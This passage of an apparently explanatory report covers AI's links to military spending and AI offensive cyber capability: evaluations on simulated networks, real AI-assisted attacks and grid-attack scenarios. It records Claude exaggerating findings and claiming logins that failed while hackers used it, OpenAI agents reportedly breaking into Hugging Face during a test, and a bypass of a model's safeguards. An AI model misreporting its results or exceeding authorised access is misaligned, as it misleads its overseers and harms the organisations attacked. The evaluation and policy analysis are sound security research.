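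Phenomenal World argues that technology companies want military contracts partly because AI has been unprofitable. These contracts are currently far too small to make up for the losses. The four contract ceilings together equal about 7% of OpenAI's operating loss in one quarter. The companies may also hope for political favour, whose value is harder to estimate. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes a close relationship between the military and the same four companies, using records that The Intercept sued to obtain.

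Military purchases mattered much more to the early chip industry than they do to AI companies, which already have civilian customers. According to the economist John Tilton, the US government bought all the integrated circuits that American companies made in 1962, mainly for missiles and spacecraft, and still bought more than a third in 1968. Those orders paid for factories before civilian customers could afford the chips.

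### How defence research affects private research

Defence research can also help companies that sell little to the armed forces. *The intellectual spoils of war?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2023) examines whether government research money replaces private research or encourages more of it. It compares private research spending with the government funding that came before it, both for industries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and for individual French firms.

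Governments may fund industries that are about to expand anyway, so a simple comparison could mislead. The researchers therefore looked at changes in funding that they could predict from defence research budgets. When a country raises its defence research budget because of a new threat, aircraft makers usually receive more of the money than food companies. The threat has little to do with the civilian market for aircraft, so a later rise in the aircraft makers' own research is better evidence that government money caused it.

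Moretti and colleagues found that, on average, a 10% increase in government-funded research led to a 5–6% increase in privately funded research. If the government funds $1 billion of an industry's research and companies fund $4 billion, an extra $100 million from the government would lead companies to spend another $200–240 million. The additional private research also raised productivity, which is the economic gain that a feedback loop requires.

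The same percentages give implausibly large results for AI, where most research funding is private. If companies spent $100 billion on research and the government $1 billion, an extra $100 million of public money would bring in $5–6 billion of private money, or $50–60 for each public dollar. The estimate is an average across many industries, and there is no good reason to expect it to hold for one with so little government funding.

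The method also has weaknesses. If governments expand defence research when its main suppliers have promising ideas, the comparison overstates the funding's effect. Spending can rise because researchers' wages rise, without much more research taking place. The estimate also leaves out what taxpayers would otherwise have done with the money.

Some of the benefit goes abroad. When a government pays for more research in an industry, foreign companies in that industry raise their research spending too. This strengthens the worldwide loop but reduces the lead the funding country gains, and some of those companies may work for its rivals.

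### Land, power and permits

Governments can help AI developers without buying anything from them. In July 2025, the US Department of Energy selected four of its sites for AI data centres and power plants, including Oak Ridge and Savannah River, which helped make America's nuclear weapons. A data centre on federal land can avoid some local planning disputes. This could save a lot of time where permits cause the longest delay, which developers say is the case in the PJM region.

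Federal help has less effect on equipment. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the US government can require suppliers to fill certain orders first. Using this power for a data centre's turbine would let the centre open sooner but make another customer wait longer. States also control many permits, and the governor of Texas has stopped them there.

### Rivalry

A government may spend more on AI because a rival has done so. Suppose each of two countries adds 50 cents of AI spending for every extra dollar the other spends. If the first country spends an extra $1 billion, the second adds $500 million, the first responds with $250 million, and so on. The loop gain is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. The first country eventually spends an extra $1.33 billion or so, and the second about $0.67 billion. If each adds 90 cents for every dollar, the totals rise to about $5.3 billion and $4.7 billion.

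Nobody has measured these responses for AI. American companies plan to spend more than $700 billion on capital in 2026, and they might spend about as much without the rivalry with China, because they also fear losing customers to one another. Rivalry between countries probably matters more for government spending and for keeping investment high when profits disappoint. It would matter far more under full automation, when Binder expects rival countries to reinvest most of their output.

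European governments provide clearer examples, though the sums are much smaller. Phenomenal World reports that the European Defence Fund has committed €800 million to AI, digital and cyber projects. The European Commission has also encouraged, but so far not required, governments to give at least 10% of their defence spending to European AI and quantum computing companies. EU countries may spend €3.4 trillion on defence by 2035, so if they all followed this advice, the companies would receive €340 billion.

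Rivalry can also make investment less efficient. The EU's rearmament plan requires at least 65% of components to come from the EU or associated countries, so it funds European factories that duplicate American ones. Investors often finance both sides of a rivalry. According to Phenomenal World, the American asset managers BlackRock and Vanguard each provided about $1.9 billion to Chinese military companies that the US government had blacklisted.

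### What military work takes away

Military contracts increase economic output if they employ people and factories that would otherwise be idle. If everyone already has a job, the military has to outbid civilian employers, and some civilian work stops, because an engineer who designs missile seekers can't design data-centre equipment at the same time.

This competition is currently modest. Venture capital deals in defence technology nearly doubled from $27 billion in 2024 to $50 billion in 2025, but Anthropic alone raised $81.3 billion in its share sale. The $1.5 trillion defence budget requested by the White House would have a larger effect. The extra $600 billion or so would be more than four-fifths of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan to invest in 2026. If the government borrowed it, interest rates would probably rise, including on the bonds that finance data centres.

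Secrecy reduces the return on what the military buys. Engineers who improve a model on a classified network may be unable to publish the improvement or use it in a commercial product. The spillovers that Moretti and colleagues found depend partly on people carrying knowledge from one project to another.

### Anthropic's exclusion from military work

A dispute over contract terms can also cut a company off from military demand. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on using it for any lawful purpose. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. The designation required military contractors to end their commercial ties with Anthropic, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules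 Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026).

That requirement threatened much more than a $200 million contract. Anthropic rents most of its computing power, and some of its suppliers, including Google, also work for the military. If those suppliers had cut all commercial ties with Anthropic, it could have lost the computers it needs to serve civilian customers. Anthropic warned that the designation could cost it billions of dollars, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety*.

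Two courts then reached different results under two laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that Hegseth's designation was illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, and a permanent injunction now blocks it. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second designation. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) attributes the difference to how the laws define a supply chain risk. The first law concerns sabotage by an adversary, while the second covers manipulation by "any person", whatever the motive.

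The appeals court accepted that Anthropic might have good intentions but found that training Claude to refuse certain tasks created the risk, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Other AI companies also train their models to refuse tasks, so the same reasoning could affect them if they disagreed with the Pentagon about what a model should do.

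Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon work was still in force in late November, but it didn't extend to the whole federal government. Contractors had to remove Anthropic's products only if a Pentagon contracting officer told them to in writing. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

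Anthropic's sales grew quickly throughout the dispute. They might have grown faster without it, and the injunction protected the company from the most damaging version of the ban. The dispute affected the AI industry as a whole even less, because the Pentagon moved its work to other suppliers. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that officials expected in September to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October.

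### The export control on Claude Fable 5

A government that sees AI as a military asset may also restrict its sale. Claude Fable 5 is a public version of Anthropic's more powerful Mythos 5, with extra safeguards added. On 12 June 2026, days after the launch, the US Commerce Department placed export controls on both models. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that Amazon had told the government of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses.

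The control banned all use by foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, and the company switched both models off for its customers. The government let selected organisations use Mythos 5 in late June, then lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) calls the shutdown commercially costly but gives no amount. At its average second-quarter rate, Anthropic earned about $2.4 billion every 19 days. It must have lost much less than that, because customers could still use its older models. But if it lost even a tenth of that amount, the loss exceeded the ceiling of its Pentagon contract. Sales then rose strongly through October, which suggests the control did no lasting damage.

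Critics complained that the shutdown gave Chinese developers time to catch up. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the end of the controls, he also spoke of strengthening American leadership in AI. Competition with China can therefore lead officials to restrict a model, for fear that a rival will misuse it, or to lift restrictions, for fear that American companies will fall behind. GPT-5.6 was affected as well as Fable 5. The White House asked OpenAI to limit the model's first release to a small group of approved partners, and OpenAI agreed but objected to making the arrangement permanent.

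### The size of the link in peace and war

In an ordinary year, military demand probably adds slightly to AI growth. The United States spends about 3.5% of its output on its forces, and the request for autonomous systems was about 1.5% of a $900 billion defence budget. If those shares stay the same, an extra $100 of output adds $3.50 to the military budget and about five cents to spending on autonomous systems. Suppose each cent of that spending leads to two cents of private research, and each cent of the combined spending later adds two cents to output. The original $100 then leads to about 30 cents of further output, a negligible loop gain of 0.003.

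Rivalry could make the true gain larger, but even ten times this estimate would be only 0.03. A single dispute or export control can cost a company more than its military contracts bring in. For AI developers as a group, the link is therefore weakly positive in peacetime and could be negative in some years.

A wartime mobilisation would be large enough to change the economy. If the United States tripled military spending to 10.5% of output, it would spend an extra $2.1 trillion a year. If 5% of that went to AI, developers would receive about $105 billion, almost as much as OpenAI and Anthropic now earn together. The other $2 trillion of spending, nearly three times what the four largest data-centre builders plan to invest in 2026, would compete with developers for engineers, power equipment and capital.

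Military demand would probably reduce total AI capacity for the first two or three years. Chip factories and turbine makers couldn't expand in time, so the military would mostly take computing power away from civilian customers. A war that stopped chip exports from Taiwan would make the loss far worse. The civilian economy would also have less room to expand than it did in 1939, when roughly one American worker in six was unemployed.

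The effect could turn positive later if the government paid for new chip factories and power plants and gave data centres priority. These facilities would take years to build, so a short war would probably end before AI developers gained much from them.

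## How AI changes cyber operations

AI can change cyber operations sooner than it changes most weapons, because an attacker needs software and computing time, not a new factory. Armed forces, spies, criminals and the people who defend against them can all use a better model on the day they get it.

### The stages of an attack

An attacker first finds out which systems a target uses and looks for a weakness in one of them. The attacker then writes an exploit, a program that uses the weakness to get in or take control. The attacker moves from the first machine to more valuable ones and finally steals data or disrupts the system. Attackers try to avoid notice throughout.

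AI has improved some of these stages more than others. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well models write exploits. On their combined results, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected organisations in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend (plausible range 3–13 months). Progress in finding weaknesses is less clear, because older models were already good at it and companies began to spend far more on searching for them at about the same time.

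OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later got a perfect score on one of the exploit tests. Its training data might have included those flaws, so OpenAI wrote a new test with 20 newer flaws. OpenAI reports that Astra did much better on it than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported.

AI models' ability to evade detection has improved less than their other cyber skills. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports that Astra had a 100% success rate at finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored 52% at evading detection, up from 51%. It also failed to break into fully hardened targets.

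### How long a task AI can complete

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked these skills since 2023. One of its measures is the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by the time a human expert would need. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used estimates for the rest. To keep the results comparable, it limited each model to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) per task.

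In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing almost threefold a year. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, or almost sixfold a year, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* With any single model left out, the February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, could manage tasks that take experts about 16 minutes. Doubling every 4.7 months would have raised that to about 40 minutes by April 2026, but Mythos Preview completed all six tasks that take experts eight hours or more, every time it tried. AISI can't tell how much longer a task it could complete, because the longest in the set takes 12 hours. Six tasks are also too few to establish a new trend.

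### Simulated company networks

Real attacks combine many skills, but short tasks test them one at a time, so AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A full takeover requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first full takeover by a model. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of its ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

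Defenders of real networks watch for intruders and respond to them, but The Last Ones had no active defenders and few defensive tools. Models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. They also started with access to the network, so they didn't have to break in. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems, but AISI couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

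AISI then spent five months building a harder network, called Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. The network separates offices, administrators and researchers, encrypts or signs internal traffic, and runs automated protection on its machines. The designers did not plant a route through it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both models had taken control of the research section in every completed run.

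| Simulated network | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, which includes industrial controls | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
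| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The cost is falling quickly too. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per success for GPT-6 Astra, and 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, released about two and a half months later. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Assuming an expert charges $100 an hour, $168 would pay for less than two hours of their time.

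Zero Energy was still easier to attack than a well-run company in some respects. It had no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. AISI also switched off the models' safeguards and a Windows feature that protects passwords. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though they had no login details.

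However, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that many working company networks may be less secure than the simulated one. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks it is possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks without human help. He doesn't claim that they could get past a capable security team, and Irregular's evasion scores suggest that doing so would be the hardest part.

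### Attacks outside the laboratory

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that suspected Chinese state hackers had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers broke into several. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80–90% of the work. If the remaining 10–20% took people as long as before, and Claude's share took almost no time, the same team could run five to ten times as many operations. That is an upper limit, because the hackers also had to check Claude's results. Anthropic said Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or claimed to have login details that didn't work.

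In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills.

The NCSC has reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. Some interrupted services or gave attackers a foothold for later. The attackers used weaknesses that defenders already knew about. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but it didn't let the attackers do anything an ordinary attacker couldn't. This kind of progress needs much less advanced AI than Zero Energy, where the models had to find their own way in.

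It is often hard to establish how much AI contributed to a cyberattack. In late November 2026, an attack disrupted online services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, though pensions and benefits continued as normal. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack, but the government has not identified the tools or the attackers.

### Why past attacks did little lasting damage

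Cyber attacks have rarely changed the course of a war. *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reviews the record since 1991 and finds that the effects were often temporary, reversible and hard to coordinate with other military action. Attacks helped most when the attacker was already much stronger, as Russia was in Georgia in 2008. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, its cyber attacks on communications and energy systems had limited effects, and Ukraine recovered quickly. Spying has a much better record, because a spy doesn't need to succeed at a particular hour and one success may be enough.

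Bahrami and colleagues attribute these limits to people. A team can prepare only so many targets and exploits, and once it uses an exploit, defenders learn about the weakness and repair it. If AI could keep producing new attacks faster than the victim recovered, temporary damage would become permanent in practice. A system that takes three days to restore is out of service 10% of the time if attackers succeed once every 30 days, and half the time if they succeed every six days.

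The argument depends on attackers speeding up more than defenders. If AI also cut recovery to one day, the system attacked every six days would be out of service only 17% of the time. Attackers would also need a steady supply of new weaknesses. The two lead authors work for Dreadnode, which builds AI tools for cyber attacks, and Cisco, which sells protection against them, so both companies could gain if governments accepted the argument. So far, no AI-assisted campaign has shown the continuous disruption described in the paper.

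### Stolen models and designs

Theft can have lasting effects because the victim can't take the information back. It matters most for AI models, because a thief can copy a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, and run the model straight away on suitable chips. A 2024 study by the research organisation RAND identified 38 ways to steal model weights, including hacking, bribing an employee and entering the building.

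Andrea and Mauro Gilli argued in 2019 that modern weapons depend so much on engineers' experience and specialised suppliers that a country can't easily copy them from stolen plans. A stolen chip design is likewise of little use without a factory able to make the chip.

The advantage from stealing a model also fades. Many developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. AISI found that the leading ones performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. A group that stole the best closed model would therefore be several months ahead of open-weight models. To keep up with the best closed models, it would have to steal each new one or improve the stolen model itself.

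Even so, in the simplest case, a company that is eight months ahead loses its whole lead on the day its model is stolen. It then regains a lead only by improving its own models faster than the thief improves the copy. The thief also doesn't have to train the model, so it has more chips left to run it. Theft therefore speeds up the followers and makes leading less profitable.

A developer can reduce the risk by letting fewer employees handle the weights and by isolating the computers that store them, but these measures slow researchers down. Restricting which customers can use a model doesn't always prevent unauthorized use. Surnow's CSIS article *Who Pays?* notes reports that people used Mythos without permission even though Anthropic strictly limited access.

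### What attacks cost the economy

A single cyberattack can be very expensive. Surnow lists ransoms of $4.4 million from Colonial Pipeline in 2021, $15 million from the casino company Caesars in 2023 and $19 million from the law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges in 2026. Other costs are often larger than the ransom. A data breach at the credit company Equifax involved no ransom but cost at least $1.8 billion in immediate expenses, legal settlements and security improvements.

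States can also use cyber theft to pay for weapons. In February 2025, North Korean hackers stole $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, roughly 5% of North Korea's estimated yearly output. Few cyber operations bring a state so much money relative to the size of its economy.

Estimates for whole countries are much less certain, because many victims don't report attacks. The White House Council of Economic Advisers put the cost to the United States at $57–109 billion in 2016, or 0.3–0.6% of output. The British government estimated in November 2025 that significant attacks cost the country £14.7 billion a year, about 0.5% of output. Both estimates cover attacks from before the AI models of 2026, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how much AI has added to the cost.

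If AI doubled the British losses over five years, output would be about 0.5% lower by the end, reducing growth by 0.1 percentage points a year. During those years, this would offset roughly all of the productivity growth from AI in Acemoglu's low estimate, but only about a seventh of it in Aghion and Bunel's.

Those totals also leave out much of the money that companies spend on protection. The research firm Gartner forecast that the world would spend $213 billion on information security in 2025. Some of this money goes to AI developers. Surnow links the rise in Anthropic's valuation and in demand for Claude to the release of Mythos, though Claude's use in programming was also growing fast. So better models can increase AI revenue by making attacks more dangerous, but customers who spend more on security have less to spend on everything else.

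Surnow expects small companies and foreign ones to suffer most. For two months, only about 50 organisations could use Mythos. Anthropic later extended access to about 200, mostly large multinationals. Even with access, small companies might not be able to afford the model or the staff to use it.

### How quickly defenders repair flaws

AI can help a system's owner, as well as an attacker, find its weaknesses. Epoch AI counted serious flaws reported by 21 large organisations, including users of Mythos Preview. In April 2026 the count was 142% above its 2025 average, and in May it was 262% above. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that AI models had done a year's worth of its usual testing in under three weeks.

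AI can also repair software flaws. In August 2025, in the final of a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, AI systems found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and fixed 43 of them. Each task cost about $152 on average. Fixing a planted flaw is easier than changing a program that thousands of companies use in different ways, but models have improved a great deal since the contest.

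A software fix protects a system only once someone has installed it. According to Surnow, the time between a flaw's announcement and a usable attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 1.5 days in 2026. Verizon found in 2025 that organisations took a median of 32 days to fix flaws in exposed network equipment and completely fixed only 54% of them. The 1.5-day and 32-day figures come from different sets of flaws, but together they suggest that a typical organisation is exposed for about a month.

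At these speeds, faster repairs help defenders much more than faster attacks help attackers. Halving the attack time again would lengthen the exposure by less than a day, while halving the repair time would shorten it by 16 days. Haigh advises organisations to fix flaws within hours, which would almost close the gap but leave little time to check that a repair didn't break something else.

The US government is trying to speed up this work for essential services. On 14 July 2026, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that uses advanced models such as Mythos to find flaws and tell public agencies and private companies which ones to fix first. S&P Global (2026) reports that Gold Eagle stems from an executive order of 2 June, which also directed agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools.

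Gold Eagle could save small utilities from sorting through thousands of warnings, but they would still have to install the fixes. Michael Coe of the American Public Power Association, which represents local utilities, said the industry must be ready to install fixes as quickly as AI finds flaws. The announcement set a goal of acting before attackers do, and progress should be judged by whether repair times fall.

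### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Defenders have the better long-term prospects in modern software. They can examine the original code before release, run many AI searches at once and fix a flaw for every user with one automatic update. Suppose programmers add n serious flaws a year and defenders remove a share r of the remaining ones each year. The number of flaws then settles at

F = n/r

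If software gains 100 new flaws a year and a quarter of all existing flaws are removed each year, the total levels off at 400. If AI doubles the share removed, the total levels off at 200. But if AI also doubles the amount of new code written each year, and that code is no safer, the total returns to 400.

The case of the programming tool curl suggests that defenders can get ahead of attackers. Curl's maintainers had already checked the code with several AI tools before they tried Mythos Preview, which found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. But curl is one of the most carefully checked programs in the world, and most companies' own software has not been checked that carefully.

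AI may favor attackers because they need only one way in, while defenders have to protect every machine. Each newly discovered flaw also gives defenders another patch to install. Anthropic reported that users of Mythos found more than 10,000 flaws within a month of its release. A company that already takes a month to install patches may fall further behind as more are released. A published patch can also help attackers find the flaw it fixes.

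Users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models and run them privately for much less than closed models cost, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Haigh expects open models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. Defenders with early access to closed models therefore have perhaps four to seven months to find and fix flaws before almost anyone can search for them with equally good AI.

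That is plenty of time to fix a web browser that updates itself within days, and probably enough for a company that takes a month, but it is not enough for old equipment. Some industrial controllers stay in use for decades, and their owners can update them only when a plant shuts down for maintenance. AI can find a flaw in such a controller in hours, but if the manufacturer no longer supplies fixes, the owner may have to wait years to replace the controller.

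The NCSC advises owners to take internet-facing systems offline if they can't scan, repair or monitor them. This can protect an old controller without changing its software, but also stops engineers from operating the equipment remotely. Until owners isolate or replace old equipment, AI will probably help its attackers more than its defenders.

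## Attacks on power grids and data centres

Much of the power grid also runs on the old industrial controllers that owners struggle to update. These are part of the grid's operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as generators, pumps and switches. An intruder in a power company's office network can steal or delete files, but one who reaches its operational technology may be able to cut off the electricity.

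### How an outage slows its own repair

A long power cut reverses the growth loops, as factories stop making transformers and chips, and data centres stop earning money. A large outage also creates a reinforcing loop, because the crews repairing it need fuel, telephones and working computers, which are harder to get without power.

Suppose a region loses a share D of its electricity supply, and crews can normally restore a fraction r of what is still missing each day. If their capacity falls in proportion to the lost supply, then

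D′ = −rD(1 − D)

where D′ is the daily change in D. With an illustrative r of 0.5 and no such feedback, crews would restore nine-tenths of the lost supply in 4.6 days, however large the outage was. With the feedback, they need 4.8 days if the region starts by losing 10% of its supply, 9 days if it loses 90% and 13.6 days if it loses 99%. Help from outside would shorten the longer times.

Restarting a whole grid is also harder than reconnecting part of one. Most power plants need electricity to start, so engineers begin with the few that can start alone, then add customers and plants in small steps to keep supply and demand equal. After a local outage, they can draw power from the neighbouring grid, which is still running. The computer scientist Alvaro Cardenas told UC Santa Cruz (2024) that cyber attacks had caused local blackouts but never a system-wide collapse, which could leave a country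 without power for several days.

Even a grid collapse need not last a week if the equipment is undamaged. In April 2025, a technical failure blacked out almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal, and operators restored nearly all supply within a day. To black out a region for a week, an attacker would have to either keep stopping crews from restoring power or damage equipment that takes months or years to replace, such as large transformers.

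### What recorded attacks have done

On 23 December 2015, Russian state hackers caused the first confirmed blackout by cyber attack. They attacked three Ukrainian distribution companies and cut power to about 225,000 customers for one to six hours, according to OT Security Notes (2026). A second attack a year later blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour.

In December 2025, attackers hit about 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million people. They damaged control equipment, and operators lost remote contact with some of the sites, but the supply of electricity and heat continued. In the same campaign, the attackers used a data-wiping program against a manufacturing company, but not against the energy sites. CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, suspected that a language model had helped to write that program.

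The evidence that attackers used AI is stronger for the attacks on American water systems in the summer of 2026. Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* reports that US officials warned that hackers were using an AI-generated script against a type of device that played a key role in those attacks. Around the same time, hackers whom The Telegraph described as Iran-backed forced a British power plant to shut down for four days. A security specialist told Axios, with medium confidence, that the same group was behind both the water system attacks and the shutdown.

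| Attack | Effect | Evidence that AI was involved |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | 225,000 customers lost power for 1–6 hours | None |
| Ukraine, 2016 | Part of Kyiv lost power for about an hour | None |
| Poland, December 2025 | Damaged controls but no blackout | Suspected in one program, used against a manufacturer |
| American water systems, summer 2026 | Pressure changes and precautionary boil-water notices in some towns | US officials reported an AI-generated script |
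| British power plant, summer 2026 | Four-day shutdown, no effect on the national supply | None made public |

The two incidents of 2026 did little damage. The Washington Free Beacon's *A Cyberattack That Will Live in Infamy*, an opinion article that warns of much worse to come, calls the British plant relatively minor and the break-in relatively unsophisticated. Experts told Axios that AI mainly reduces the time and knowledge attackers need to exploit existing weaknesses. Attackers once had to buy a controller or study its manuals before they could attack it.

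It is harder to establish whether AI has made attacks more damaging overall. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found strong evidence that criminals and states use AI in cyber operations, but was uncertain whether this had made them more severe overall. It also concluded that AI could not yet carry out attacks autonomously, but models have since done so on simulated networks.

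Warnings have become more urgent. Rankiteo's *An AI cyberattack could turn off America's lights* reports that on 27 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other organisations predicted that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread within months. Some of those companies sell security products, so they may benefit from the alarm. *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026) quotes Alexander Fitzsimmons, a senior US energy official, as saying that expanding the grid for AI also gives attackers more targets.

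### What a $100 billion blackout would take

Matthew van der Merwe examined the worst case in *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a July 2026 study from GovAI, an AI policy research institute. He estimates that a cyberattack on the grid would have to leave around 100 million people without power for roughly a week to cause $100 billion of damage. That is about 10,000 times as much disruption as any recorded grid cyberattack has caused.

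The Ukrainian attack of 2015 gives a rough check on the second figure. If each of the 225,000 customers represented 2.5 people and the average outage lasted three hours, the attack caused about 70,000 person-days without power. GovAI's scenario involves 700 million person-days, which is indeed 10,000 times as many.

The cost is less certain. GovAI's figures imply damage of about $143 per person per day, or roughly 60% of average American output. That is reasonable compared with the 2003 North American blackout, which cost the United States an estimated $4–10 billion, or $100–250 per person per day if about 40 million Americans lost power for an average of one day. But a 2015 study by the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge implies a much higher cost. Its scenario was an attack that left 93 million people without power, according to Insurance Journal. Fortune (2015) puts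 the blackout at about four days and the loss at $243 billion, including indirect effects. That is about $650 per person per day, and at that rate a blackout affecting 100 million people would cause $100 billion of damage in a day and a half.

Standard methods of estimating outage costs don't resolve this, because they mainly cover ordinary outages. ORNL, a US government laboratory, describes a calculator that estimates what households would pay to avoid an outage and what businesses would lose. In a week-long blackout, costs could rise sharply once water pumps and hospital generators ran out of fuel, though factories could make up some lost production later. Even at the Lloyd's rate, a $100 billion attack would be about 2,000 times as disruptive as the one in Ukraine.

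GovAI considers two ways to cause such a blackout. An attacker could damage critical equipment, or start a chain of failures and then prevent recovery. GovAI finds no single technical skill that is essential to either. The main constraint is coordinating many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. This helps to explain an apparent conflict with the Council on Foreign Relations, which judged that security measures were unlikely to stop a determined and capable adversary. An attacker who can get into one utility still needs a large organisation to keep a third of the country without power.

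### Whether AI agents could do the coordinating

AI agents might replace much of that organisation. Human experts are scarce, but a developer, or someone who has stolen the model, can run hundreds of copies of it with enough chips. GPT-6 Astra, released after GovAI's study, can already take over AISI's hardened Zero Energy network. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) argues that autonomous cyber weapons of this kind could plausibly lead to catastrophe.

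Even with many copies of an agent, attackers would still face utilities that use different equipment in different arrangements, and they can't rehearse on the real grid without revealing themselves. Each additional target also increases the chance of discovery. If each of 100 intrusions had only a 2% chance of being noticed before the attack, independently of the others, the chance that none was noticed would be 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. One discovery could be enough to warn every utility. Evading detection is also the skill in which Astra improved least.

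If AI agents caused a blackout, engineers could still disconnect the network, drive to a substation and operate it by hand. AI may therefore make attacks easier to coordinate within a few years without making it easy to prolong a blackout. Nobody has published a test of many agents against a realistic grid with active defenders, so the size of the effect is unknown.

GovAI argues that the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for expensive safeguards aimed at that scenario alone. An AI system that let less skilled attackers cause so much damage would probably create more serious dangers elsewhere first. The most capable states may already be able to carry out such an attack, but fear of retaliation or escalation deters them outside an active conflict, so it is unclear how much AI would add to the risk they pose.

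GovAI finds $10 billion attacks qualitatively easier and thinks they would make a more useful threshold. At GovAI's implied cost of $143 per person per day, such an attack would have to leave ten million people without power for a week. BlueDot Impact notes that the NotPetya malware caused more than $10 billion of damage worldwide in 2017 without a blackout of this kind. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models a smaller grid attack, in which about a million customers lose power and the attacker aims for billions of dollars in losses. At the same cost per person and 2.5 people per customer, that outage would have to last almost six days to cause $2 billion of damage.

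### Protecting equipment without delaying it

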